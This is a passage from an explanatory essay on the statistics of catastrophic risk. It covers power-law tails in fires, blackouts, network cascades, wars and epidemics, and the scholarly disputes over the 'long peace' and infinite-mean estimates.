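The tail exponent is $h/g$. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* credits the argument to William Reed and Barry Hughes, who suggested that it might explain the sizes of incomes and cities. It might also explain the sizes of fires, epidemics and escalating wars.

The growth needn't be steady. *On the Emergence of a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19* (2020) models counties where case numbers grow by a random factor each day and outbreaks have lasted different lengths of time. The total still has a power-law tail, provided the tail of the daily growth rate is not too heavy. *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law* (2015) reports that Reed and Hughes's result also covers branching processes that grow on average.

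In this model, a slower response makes very large fires much more likely. If a fire grows at 10 percent an hour and firefighters have a 15 percent chance per hour of stopping it, the exponent is 1.5, and 32 fires in a million grow a thousandfold. If their chance falls to 8 percent, the exponent is 0.8, and 4,000 in a million do. The mean size also becomes infinite, unless the fire runs out of fuel.

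This result depends on $h$ staying constant as the disaster grows. But large fires, for example, attract more firefighters. If the chance of stopping rises in proportion to size, as $kx$, the same calculation gives $P(X>x) = e^{-(k/g)(x-1)}$, which is a thin exponential tail. If a disaster instead disables the people who would stop it, the chance of stopping falls with size and the tail gets fatter. To judge whether a global risk is fat-tailed for this reason, we would need to know how well the response keeps up with disasters larger than any seen so far.

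### Systems that drive themselves to the edge

The branching model doesn't explain why a real system would have an $R$ close to 1. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed an explanation based on a model of a sandpile. Grains land one at a time on a grid of squares. When a square holds four grains, it topples and passes one to each neighbour, which may then topple too. Grains that reach the edge fall off.

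At first the pile is low and avalanches are small, so sand accumulates and later avalanches spread further. Eventually the pile is steep enough for avalanches to carry sand over the edge as fast as it arrives, and the pile stays near that state. Avalanche sizes then follow a power law, up to the size of the grid. This is called self-organized criticality because the system reaches the critical point without anyone tuning it. *Self-organization without conservation* (2009) describes a branching version, in which $R$ changes as sand arrives and leaves, and settles at 1.

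The physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle gave a different explanation in 1999, based on design. They considered a forester who places firebreaks to protect as much timber as possible. The forester divides the land finely where sparks are common and leaves large unbroken stands where they are rare, so fires in those stands are rare but large. Fire sizes can then follow a power law even when the system is far from a critical point.

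A forest with two regions shows the trade-off. Suppose that the damage from a spark is 1 divided by the region's share of the firebreaks, and that sparks are 100 times as common in the first region. The plan that minimises average damage gives the first region 10/11 of the firebreaks and the second 1/11. A spark then does 1.1 units of damage in the first region and 11 in the second, for an average of 1.2. An even split would average 2. But if the forester was wrong and sparks are equally common in both regions, the optimised forest loses an average of 6 units per spark, while the evenly protected one still loses 2. The forester's ignorance affects the actual damage because the forester placed the firebreaks according to a mistaken forecast.

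### Cascades on networks

Real failures spread along particular links. In 2002 the sociologist Duncan Watts studied networks in which each member fails once a certain fraction of its neighbours have failed. If that fraction is a fifth, a member with five or fewer neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, but a member with six fails only after two do. Adding links gives failures more routes to spread, but it also makes each member less vulnerable to the failure of any one neighbour.

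Cascades can't travel far in a network with very few links, and almost every shock dies out at once in a network with very many. Between these extremes, one failure can bring down much of the network. Watts found that cascade sizes followed a power law near the sparse end of this range. Near the dense end, nearly all cascades were tiny and a very few were almost total, with little in between. A record of small failures from such a network would give hardly any warning of a large one.

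*Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) finds a similar split in a model where the load on a failed part shifts to other parts and may overload them. In well-connected networks, most failures are either small or complete. In small, sparse networks, the two groups merge, and failure sizes approximately follow a power law with an exponential cut-off.

In 2010, Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues studied two networks that depend on each other, using Italy's 2003 blackout as their example. Power stations need a communication network to control them, and the communication network needs power. When a node in one network fails, it disables its partner in the other, which cuts off further nodes, and the failures continue back and forth between the networks. If each node has four random links on average, a single network keeps a large connected part until 75 percent of its nodes have failed,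 while a pair of interdependent networks collapses at 39 percent. The collapse is abrupt, with the share of nodes still working together dropping from 31 percent to almost none.

### Blackouts

Electricity blackouts are a good test of these ideas because cascades certainly occur in power grids and the records are long. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) compared 427 North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998 with avalanches in a simulated sandpile. After rescaling, the two size distributions looked very similar. About half of the blackouts were related to weather, but excluding them hardly changed the distribution. The proposed explanation is that rising demand pushes the grid towards its limits, much as new grains steepen a sandpile, while blackouts lead companies to strengthen the grid.

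Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, used the same database, extended to 2002, and also found a power law, with exponent 1, but they disputed the sandpile explanation. About 30 percent of blackouts happened in July and August, and the times between blackouts had a fatter tail than the exponential one they expected from a sandpile model. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, replied that the waiting times fit random triggers whose frequency slowly changes, and that triggers are not evidence of how failures spread afterwards. This answers the objection, but it isn't evidence for the sandpile explanation.

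Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, argue that blackout sizes have a power-law tail because city populations do, not because of criticality. When line failures split a grid into islands, the power shortage in an island depends mainly on the size of its largest city. For US blackouts from 2002 to 2018, they estimate an exponent of 1.31 for the number of customers affected, with a standard error of 0.08, which is close to their estimate of 1.37 for US city populations. In their simulations, the power law in blackout sizes disappears when city sizes are thin-tailed.

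Nesti and colleagues also simulated the German grid. Even when lines were heavily loaded, 90 percent of blackouts involved just one disconnection, unlike a branching cascade with many small steps. However, the simulated blackouts did not have a power-law tail. They attribute this to the network's small size, fewer than 600 nodes, so the simulation can't confirm the main claim.

More recent data come from local distribution networks, where storms cause many of the largest events. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, studied five US utilities and measured each event by the customer minutes of supply lost.

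| Record | Measure of size | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|
| North America, 1984–2002 (Weron and Simonsen) | power lost | 1 |
| North America, 1984–2006 (Carreras and colleagues) | power lost | 1.16 |
| Same record | customers affected | 0.82 |
| United States, 2002–2018 (Nesti and colleagues) | customers affected | 1.31 |
| Five US utilities (Ahmad and Dobson) | customer minutes lost | 0.71 to 1.44 |

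All of these tails are thinner than that of a critical branching process, which has an exponent of 1/2. This counts against the simplest version of that model but doesn't rule out every critical process, because the number of customers affected isn't the number of failed parts. The estimates lie on both sides of 1, so the data don't settle whether an unbounded version of the curve would have a finite mean. The choice of threshold also affects the estimates. Carreras and colleagues got 0.82 by fitting blackouts that affected more than 90,000 customers, and they cite two other fits to similar North American data, with thresholds of 230,000 and 291,000, that gave 1.3 and 1.14. A lognormal distribution would also look steeper at higher thresholds.

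City sizes can't explain the local results. One of the five utilities, in Muscatine, Iowa, has fewer than 12,000 customers, yet its exponent is 0.74. Similar tails seem to have different causes in different parts of the same industry, as one would expect from theory. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) lists several ways a power law can arise, including growth in proportion to current size, optimisation, critical states and the combination of two exponentials. So a power law in a disaster record does not show that the system is near a critical point.

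The cause affects which precautions make sense. Carreras and colleagues warn that some measures against small blackouts can eventually make large ones more likely. If Nesti and colleagues are right, strengthening the grid makes big blackouts only modestly less frequent and doesn't change the exponent, so local generators and storage may be a better investment.

Whatever the cause, large blackouts account for much of the harm. Carreras and colleagues estimate that in the western North American grid, blackouts above 1,000 megawatts carry about 12 times the risk (probability multiplied by cost) of those between 100 and 1,000, if cost grows as the 1.5th power of the megawatts lost. If cost is proportional to the megawatts lost, they carry nearly 3 times the risk. The largest blackout in that record was about 30,000 megawatts. Adding one hypothetical blackout of the entire western grid, at 150,000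 megawatts, makes the estimated risk of large blackouts almost five times as high under the 1.5th-power assumption.

This makes averages hard to measure. An earlier paper, *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025), concludes that utilities can't estimate the mean cost of large blackouts from the data they have. By the figures in the 2026 paper, one utility would need about 160,000 large events to bring the standard error of the mean customer minutes lost in such events down to 10 percent. It has about 134 a year, so this would take about 1,200 years. Averaging the logarithms of the losses requires about 200 events, but this measures the slope of the tail, not the expected loss.

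### Dragon kings

A fitted power law can also underestimate the largest events. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, Sornette (2009) uses "dragon kings" for extreme events that come from a different mechanism than smaller events and lie beyond the power law the smaller ones follow. According to *Prediction* (2010), the "dragon" is an animal outside the normal kingdom, and the "king" refers to monarchs whose wealth sometimes exceeds what the distribution of their subjects' wealth would suggest.

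In a branching cascade or a sandpile, a large event starts the same way as a small one but doesn't stop as soon. The same idea has been applied to great earthquakes. A dragon king, by contrast, has its own cause, so it may have its own warning signs. Sornette links dragon kings to tipping points and gives six examples, including earthquakes, epileptic seizures and financial crashes. The near-total collapses in dense networks also fit the description.

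The evidence for dragon kings is mixed. *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) reports clear signs of them in many systems but calls the field "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are scarce. *Finite System-Size Effects in Self-Organized Criticality Systems* (2021) finds that blackout sizes depart from a straight power law and may have a second component of extreme events, though a handful of events can create that impression by chance. Findings can also depend on how an event is defined. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) finds dragon kings in financial markets when it treats a run of losses as one event instead of counting each day separately. It also reports successful warnings before the 2006 peak in US house prices and before falls in Chinese shares, but judging the method would require counting false alarms and missed crashes too.

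If dragon kings exist among global risks, fitting a curve to ordinary disasters is the wrong way to estimate them, and the error could be large even if the curve fits those disasters very well.

### The global system

In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) treat the world's trade, politics, infrastructure and culture as one connected system. They take the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough benchmark for a global catastrophe. In their account, the risk depends on hazards such as wars and asteroids, but also on how vulnerable the system is and how much it amplifies the initial damage. They also include "latent" risks, which become active only in certain conditions. For example, survivors of a collapse might find that their predecessors had used up the easily accessible fossil fuels.

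Their review draws on earlier work. In 2013 the physicist and sociologist Dirk Helbing applied the idea of cascading failure to global networks under the name "hyper-risks". In 2015 Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues described "synchronous failure". They wrote that human activity was growing in scale and that its parts were becoming more connected and less diverse. As a result, they argued, stresses can build up slowly and then release suddenly, several can strike at once, and a failure in one system can spread to others.

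Some of these trends are easy to document. The number of air passengers doubled from 2 billion to 4 billion a year between 2000 and 2019, which helps diseases spread. A few grains supply much of the world's food, so one disease could cause crop failures in many countries at once. Reliance on the same few AI models could create a similar weakness. It is harder to show that these trends lead to global catastrophe. Arnscheidt and colleagues mention the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, an example of amplification that cost billions of dollars in lost trade but that the world economy absorbed.

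Connection also protects people. A country with a failed harvest can import food, and a city hit by an earthquake can receive doctors from abroad. Arnscheidt and colleagues accept this, and argue that connection makes a system safer against small shocks but more exposed to large ones. They borrow the example of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but it also means that if one falls, they all do.

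Suppose each of 100 separate ladders has a 1 percent chance of falling in a year. On average one falls, and the chance that all of them fall is 1 in $10^{200}$. If the ladders are tied together and have a one in 1,000 chance of all falling, the average loss drops tenfold, to 0.1 ladders a year, but losing all 100 becomes far more likely. Tying them is worthwhile if losing 100 ladders is 100 times as bad as losing one, but it may be a terrible choice if the loss is a civilisation that can't recover.

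Whether the real world resembles the tied ladders depends partly on how people respond. Help can fail when everyone needs it at once. For example, governments often restrict exports when world food prices jump, and Arnscheidt and colleagues note that this usually pushes prices up further. But people can also cut connections, such as by closing airports or isolating part of a power grid before a failure reaches it.

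None of this work provides a tail exponent for global catastrophes. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe their framework as conceptual and incomplete. Power engineers can estimate $R$ because power lines fail often, but failures that spread through food, finance and government together are too rare for anyone to estimate it for the world.

Attempts to quantify such cascades have to assume values for the missing quantities. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* projects 19 indicators, including economic output and trade, to 2075 under five disaster scenarios. In the model, the world recovers from even a severe single catastrophe within 25 years. With three to five catastrophes at once and a "modest interaction effect" between them, it enters an economic decline that leads towards extinction. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the strength of the interaction, which is assumed rather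 than measured. The size of each shock is also an assumption. A "high" impact, for instance, means a 50 percent change in an indicator's growth rate.

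## The record of wars

Nobody has a record of global collapses, but historians have estimated war deaths going back two thousand years, and a few of those wars killed more than ten million people. In the 1940s the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson studied a list of wars between 1820 and 1945. He concluded that the sizes of wars followed a power law and that new wars began at random, with the same chance every year (a Poisson process). Together these patterns make a stationary model, meaning one whose rules never change, and if it is right, a long quiet period is due to chance.

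### Wars between states since 1823

*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested both patterns with better methods and more data. The data come from the Correlates of War project, which lists 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and each caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. The largest is the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths.

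A power law fits well for wars with more than 7,061 deaths, with a tail exponent of 0.53 (Clauset gives the density exponent, 1.53) and a standard error of 0.07. In the simulation test described in the first section, 78 percent of the artificial records differed from their own fitted curves at least as much as the real record did. The gaps between wars, which average 1.91 years, also passed the test, but with a lower figure of 13 percent.

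The random timing of wars may hide some structure. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* finds that the gaps between interstate conflicts from 1816 to 2014 followed a power law, with consistent results for individual pairs of states. A pair that has just fought may therefore be more likely to fight again soon. Richardson's pattern could still hold for the world as a whole, because many independent sequences of this kind look nearly random when merged.

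*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) estimates a 43 percent chance per century of another war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. That estimate depends heavily on the Second World War itself, the only one of the 95 wars in the record to be that deadly. Combining that 1-in-95 frequency with the average of one new war every 1.91 years gives almost the same figure without any fitted curve. The fitted power law gives 37 percent, and moving its exponent by one standard error either way gives a range of 23 to 55 percent.

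### Conflicts since AD 1

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a much longer record. It covers 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 with more than 3,000 deaths each, counting civilians as well as soldiers. Most are wars, including civil wars, but a few are mass killings by dictatorships such as Stalin's. For conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, they estimate a shape parameter $\xi$ of 1.50, with a standard error of 0.12. This corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.67, so the mean is finite only because world population limits the death toll.

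Cirillo and Taleb estimate this mean by stretching the scale of deaths so that the ceiling moves to infinity. If $H$ is the world population and $L$ the smallest toll considered, a toll of $y$ becomes

$$\varphi(y) = L - H \ln\frac{H-y}{H-L}$$

With a population of 7.2 billion, the transformation barely changes the death tolls of recorded wars. A toll of 73 million becomes 73.4 million. But a toll of half of humanity becomes 5 billion, and a toll of 99 percent becomes 33 billion. The transformed tolls have no upper limit, so Cirillo and Taleb can fit an ordinary fat-tailed curve to them and then reverse the transformation to find the mean.

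For this step they convert each death toll to the same share of the 2015 population. Among conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths on that scale, the average toll in the record is 17.7 million and the corrected mean is 36.9 million, about twice as high. The ratio ranges from 1.85 to 2.88 with other thresholds.

The correction is less precise than these figures suggest. The published formula and parameters give a mean of about 30 million, or 1.7 times the recorded average. Changing the shape parameter by one standard error lowers the mean to 22 million or raises it to 42 million. About three-fifths of the 30 million comes from wars that would kill a larger share of humanity than any on record. The worst recorded war by that measure was China's Three Kingdoms war in the third century, which killed about 19 percent. Cirillo and Taleb are right that the recorded average is probably too low, but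 the size of the error depends on the part of the curve beyond the largest recorded war, where there are no data.

The old figures are also very uncertain. Estimates of deaths in China's eighth-century An Lushan rebellion range from 8 million to 36 million. Such errors don't change the exponent much, because doubling half the tolls, for example, doesn't change the slope of a power law. Cirillo and Taleb removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random, repeated this 100,000 times, and found that the exponent stayed below 1 in more than 99 percent of cases.

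### Why the exponents differ

The two studies measure different things, as the table shows.

| | Clauset | Cirillo and Taleb |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Wars between states, 1823–2003 | Wars of all kinds and some mass killings, AD 1–2015 |
| Deaths counted | Battle deaths | Soldiers and civilians, sometimes including famine |
| Second World War | 16.6 million | 73 million |
| Threshold for the fit | 7,061 | 25,000 |
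| Conflicts above it | 51 | 331 |
| Tail exponent | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Civil wars probably account for part of the gap between the two exponents, since very large civil wars are rarer than very large wars between states, and including them makes the tail thinner. A war's rank can also change greatly depending on whether all deaths are counted or only those in battle. China's Taiping rebellion killed roughly 100,000 soldiers in battle but tens of millions of people in all. Chance may also contribute to the gap, because the exponents differ by only about one and a half standard errors. But both exponents are well below 1, so on either measure the expected toll depends mostly on how the curve behaves near its upper limit.

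### The dispute over the long peace

In 1986 the historian John Gaddis gave the name "long peace" to the four decades in which the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker included the long peace in his evidence that nearly every kind of violence had declined. He measured war deaths relative to population and attributed the decline to causes including democracy, trade and international organisations. He also discussed Richardson's power law, and accepted that a war with 100 million deaths was extremely unlikely but not "astronomically" so.

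Cirillo and Taleb think that concession defeats the argument. In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, they point out that under a fat tail the largest events almost entirely determine the average, so nobody can say that violence has fallen while remaining unsure about the largest wars. They also quote the English historian Henry Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was steadily declining after a peace of nearly forty years. In their long record, conflicts with at least 5 million deaths begin 93 years apart on average, with a typical deviation of 114 years, so several decades without one are weak evidence of a change.

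Clauset tested whether chance could explain the long peace. The test counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Clauset simulated many alternative histories by keeping the starting dates of all 95 wars and giving each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real ones. In 62 percent of these histories, there was a period of at least 64 years with five large wars or fewer. Ten large wars actually began in the 27 years that included the start of both World Wars, and even a burst comparable to that appeared in 11 percent of the simulated histories.

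The 62 percent is the chance of finding such a quiet period somewhere in the record. The long peace is a claim about one particular period, the last 64 years. If large wars arrived at a constant rate, the chance of five or fewer in that period would be about 15 percent, which is still too high to rule out luck.

Clauset then calculated that the pattern of one large war every 12.8 years would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before luck became an implausible explanation. Even with no large wars after 2003, that point would come only a few decades sooner. Clauset told Nautilus that the wait might be shorter with a model that included who was fighting, where and why.

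The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). Braumoeller fitted one power law to the sizes of wars up to the Second World War and another to those since, and could not reject the hypothesis that the two had the same slope. This test compares only the slopes, so it does not measure whether wars now begin less often.

The economist Michael Spagat had already criticised this style of argument in *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015), a reply to Cirillo and Taleb for Sense About Science USA. Suppose that in 1945 the average gap between wars with over 10 million deaths rose from 100 years to 500. Anyone who looked only at the sizes and dates of wars would need centuries to notice. The chance of seventy years without such a war is 50 percent at the old rate and 87 percent at the new one, so seventy years without one is only weak evidence that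 the rate has changed. Spagat concludes that other evidence should count too, and finds it far-fetched that Europe could descend into another world war. He also objects to treating two millennia of warfare, from Roman shield formations to nuclear attacks, as the output of one unchanging process.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers a constant risk from the lack of a visible trend, but it doesn't show that the risk has fallen. The supporting evidence is also harder to weigh than a count of wars. Alliances and trade ties can break down, as Clauset notes, and democracies can become autocracies.

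Other researchers have looked for a change without specifying its date in advance. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the same 95 wars as Clauset but modelled all of them, not just the 51 above the threshold. Slides from the University of Oslo give their formula for the chance that a war causes at most $z$ battle deaths:

$$P(Z \le z) = \left[\frac{u^{\theta}}{1+u^{\theta}}\right]^{\alpha}, \qquad u = \frac{z-1000}{\mu}$$

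For large wars this is a power law with tail exponent $\theta$, while $\mu$ and $\alpha$ adjust the curve to fit smaller ones. They found that the distribution most probably changed in 1950, with smaller wars afterwards. The date is uncertain, and the Peace Research Institute Oslo had earlier reported the same group's estimate of 1965. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the World Wars, and others around the 1830s and 1994.

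These results and Clauset's can both be right. A method that fits wars of every size can detect a shift among the many small and medium-sized ones, which a test of only large wars would miss. But because the shift may be confined to those smaller wars, a change in the whole distribution doesn't necessarily mean that the tail has become thinner.

Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, argue that the data had hidden a decline. For the years before the League of Nations existed, the Correlates of War list includes a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. The list therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was. It also omits the American, Russian, Spanish and Chinese civil wars. Spagat and colleagues use Project Mars, a newer database of 252 conventional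 wars from 1800 to 2011, and compare the number of wars that began after 1950 with the number expected if the earlier rate had continued. The last row of the table gives the same comparison for their count of the largest wars.

| Soldiers killed in action | Expected in 1951–2011 at the 1800–1950 rate | Actual number | Chance of so few if the rate was unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars in the database | 82 | 49 | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
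| Over 4,178 (the median) | 40 | 28 | About 3 in 100 |
| Over 100,000 | 4 | 4 | About 62 in 100 |

The decline in the total number of wars is too large to be due to chance, but wars that killed more than 100,000 soldiers show no sign of a decline. Ten of these began in the 151 years to 1950 and four in the 61 years after, which is the same rate. Spagat and colleagues stress that their test has little power here. Even for wars above the median, it has less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent drop in the rate at which they begin. The database thus supports the claim that conventional war has become less common, but does not settle whether the worst wars have become less common too.

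Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to divide deaths by world population. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, van Weezel (2020) finds a decline only after making this adjustment. Clauset objects that it treats every person on Earth as contributing equally to every war, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. The adjustment also makes almost any record look more peaceful, because population has grown so much. Spagat and colleagues compare the adjusted figure to a homicide rate, which people can use to judge their own danger better than they could with a total. Both positions are reasonable, because the adjusted figure measures the risk to an average person, while the raw figure is better for detecting changes in the process that generates wars.

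The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has argued that battle deaths exaggerate the decline of war because medicine now saves many soldiers who would once have died of their wounds. Spagat and colleagues reply that saving lives is part of the decline, and that battle deaths leave out soldiers' deaths from disease, which have also fallen sharply. In a later review, *Is War in Decline?* (2025), Fazal concludes that wars between great powers have declined since 1945 but that war in general may not have. Sixteen researchers continue the debate in *Is the decline of war a delusion?* (Gartzke, Spagat and colleagues, 2025).

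### What nuclear weapons may change

Nuclear weapons could make large wars rarer. Spagat and colleagues draw on historians who see the Korean War of 1950–53 as a turning point. The war came close to nuclear use, and each side tried and failed to conquer the other's half of the country. Before it, American commanders had barely considered limited war, and many in Washington thought a nuclear war could be won. Afterwards, the United States, the Soviet Union and China competed fiercely at the edges of their spheres of influence but broadly accepted the boundaries between them.

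The same weapons raise the limit on how bad a war can be. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, whereas a modern war could reach everyone. This increase in severity could easily outweigh the effect of deterrence. Suppose that deterrence halves the number of large wars but nuclear weapons make each one ten times as deadly. With an exponent of 0.53, a tenfold increase in size multiplies each war's chance of exceeding any given toll by 3.4, so with half as many wars, those exceeding that toll would be 1.7 times as frequent as before.

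A uniform tenfold increase is only one possibility. Nuclear powers might fight small wars or total ones and few in between, which would produce what Sornette calls a dragon king. We can't tell from the record since 1945, because it contains no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Cirillo and Taleb add that a nuclear war in 1960 might have left nobody to study the question. This survivorship effect applies only to wars severe enough to end such research, but those wars matter most when estimating a fat tail.

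### How some wars become so large

A war could end up in the tail of the size distribution because it started with intense fighting, lasted a long time, or escalated. A power law in war sizes doesn't distinguish between these explanations. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compares them using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 in 299 civil wars, some with foreign involvement, and 22 interstate or extra-state wars.

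They divide each year's deaths by the previous year's to get an escalation factor, so a factor of 2 means deaths doubled. In 44 percent of cases the factor is exactly 1, partly because the database often spreads a multi-year total evenly across the years. The other factors vary widely. In any further year of war, there is about a 10 percent chance that deaths at least double and a 1 percent chance that they rise at least tenfold.

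A war's annual death toll is about as likely to rise by a large factor as to fall by the same factor, and this raises the expected number of deaths. If a war that kills 1,000 people this year is equally likely to kill 10,000 or 100 next year, the expected number is 5,050. After a few years of such changes, wars that began with similar death tolls can have very different ones.

Once a civil war kills more than about 500 people a year, deaths tend to fall, and the tendency strengthens as the war grows. Clauset and colleagues suggest that rebels run out of recruits, or that the population of a single country limits the fighting. States, by contrast, can tax, conscript and bring in allies, and the data show no tendency for large wars between them to subside. In the earlier model, where growth stops at random, the tail stays fat because large wars have no such tendency. The evidence is thin, however,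 with only 97 escalation factors from 18 wars.

Clauset and colleagues then simulated wars with and without escalation. For civil wars, they drew a duration and a first-year death toll from the real data. Without escalation, every later year had the same toll as the first, which produced too few wars with 1,000 to 100,000 deaths. When they multiplied each later year's toll by a factor drawn from real wars of similar intensity, the simulated sizes closely matched the actual ones. They did not adjust any parameters to get this match, so it is fairly strong evidence.

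The interstate simulations required more assumptions because the yearly data are sparse. The version without escalation multiplied the toll of a one-year war by a randomly chosen duration and failed to produce the largest wars. The versions with escalation started from civil-war tolls multiplied by 20 and removed the brake on large wars. Applying one escalation factor a year gave a very heavy tail but slightly too few of the largest wars, while applying two closely matched the record since 1823. Several other variants also came close. These simulations show that escalation without a brake can generate the observed sizes, but they are weaker evidence that real wars grew this way, because the multiplier of 20 and the faster escalation were modeling choices.

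The model also shows that much system uncertainty remains even if its rules are correct. For a hypothetical civil war beginning in 2025 in the United States, China, India or Nigeria, most simulated death tolls lie between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

### The First World War

Clauset and colleagues cite the First World War as an example of escalation. In June 1914 an assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria in Sarajevo, and a month later Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. A war between those two alone might have been of ordinary size; the median interstate war since 1823 has 7,900 battle deaths. But within about a week Russia mobilised in support of Serbia, Germany declared war on Russia and France, and Britain entered when Germany invaded Belgium. The Ottoman Empire joined later that year, Italy in 1915 and the United States in 1917. Estimates of total deaths, including civilians,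 range from 14.7 to 18.4 million in Cirillo and Taleb's sources.

This is a clear case of amplification, but yearly escalation factors would mostly not capture it. The war had already killed hundreds of thousands of soldiers by the end of 1914, so a yearly record would show a very large first year followed by comparatively modest changes. The model takes the size of the first year as given, and Clauset and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain that size. An ordinary war is also unlikely to grow this large through yearly escalation. If each tenfold increase has a 1 percent chance, the three in a row needed for a war to grow a thousandfold would happen once in a million tries.

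The decisive step in 1914 was the war's spread from two states to many, which resembles a cascade on a network more than a random change in the intensity of fighting. Clauset and colleagues suspect that wars between states escalate faster than civil wars, and they recommend studying that escalation over shorter periods. For now, the yearly model explains why wars vary so much in size better than it explains the very largest wars.

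### The latest figures

Recent counts are high by post-war standards. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's *UCDP* (2026) reports about 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025, up from the 188,000 that PRIO reports for 2024. There were 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since the data began in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. Massacres in Sudan raised the number of civilians killed in one-sided attacks to 76,500, more than five times the 2024 figure.

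The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62 percent of all battle-related deaths. Such concentration is typical of a fat tail, and it means the course of a single war can determine whether the world total rises or falls. The Second World War killed about 12 million people a year, some 50 times the 2025 total, even though the world had less than a third of its present population.

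A few years of data can show a change in how often smaller conflicts occur. If the average were still two interstate conflicts a year and they arose independently, a year with eight or more would occur about once in 900 years. Some of the eight are connected, since Israel was fighting both Iran and Syria. The true odds are therefore less extreme, but the increase is still hard to dismiss as chance. The Uppsala programme counts conflicts with as few as 25 deaths in a year, while the Correlates of War list begins at 1,000, so the eight conflicts would not necessarily count as wars on that list.

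Data from recent years are much less informative about large wars. At the average rate since 1823, there is a 48 percent chance that at least one large interstate war, by Clauset's definition, begins in a given five-year period. At the slower rate of the long peace, the chance is 32 percent. The outbreak of one war as large as the one in Ukraine therefore favours the older, higher rate by only 1.5 to 1.

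## The record of epidemics

Epidemics have killed on the same scale as the largest wars, and their record is longer. Pamlin and Armstrong based their exponent of 0.26 for pandemics on a narrow set of data. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) used a broader list of 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19.

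The median epidemic on the list killed 76,000 people, but the average is 4.9 million because a few were enormous. The Black Death killed 137.5 million people, the sixth-century Plague of Justinian 62.5 million and the 1918 influenza 58.5 million, using the midpoint of each range of estimates. Those three account for nearly three-quarters of all deaths on the list.

### An apparently infinite mean

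Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve with a power-law tail to the 25 epidemics that killed at least 200,000 people, using the same method as for wars and a ceiling of 7.7 billion deaths. The shape parameter $\xi$ was 1.62, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.62, so the mean would be infinite without the ceiling.

The standard error is 0.52, so the estimate is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, the value below which the mean is finite. Cirillo and Taleb concede that more data might show the mean to be finite, but argue that the variance would still be infinite and sample averages unreliable. They also track the share of all recorded deaths caused by the largest epidemic. If the mean is finite, this share should shrink towards zero as the list grows. After 72 epidemics, the Black Death still accounts for 39 percent.

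For epidemics above the threshold, they report a corrected mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the record. Their published parameters give about 57 million. The 20.1 million figure seems to come from using a scale parameter that describes the whole list, not just the epidemics above the threshold. The 57 million figure is also very uncertain. Moving $\xi$ by one standard error either way, with the scale held fixed, gives a range of 14 million to 147 million.

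### A lognormal fits too

The physicist Álvaro Corral reanalysed the same 72 epidemics in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) and found that a lognormal distribution fits the entire list, while a power law with an exponent of 0.34 fits only the epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths.

To compare the two curves, Corral divided each death toll by the threshold and took the logarithm. If the tolls follow a power law, these logarithms follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. A ratio of standard deviation to mean well below 1 therefore favours the lognormal. The power law passes this test only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. When the comparison includes smaller epidemics, the lognormal fits significantly better. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) likewise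 concludes that the data may be compatible with a power law but don't establish one.

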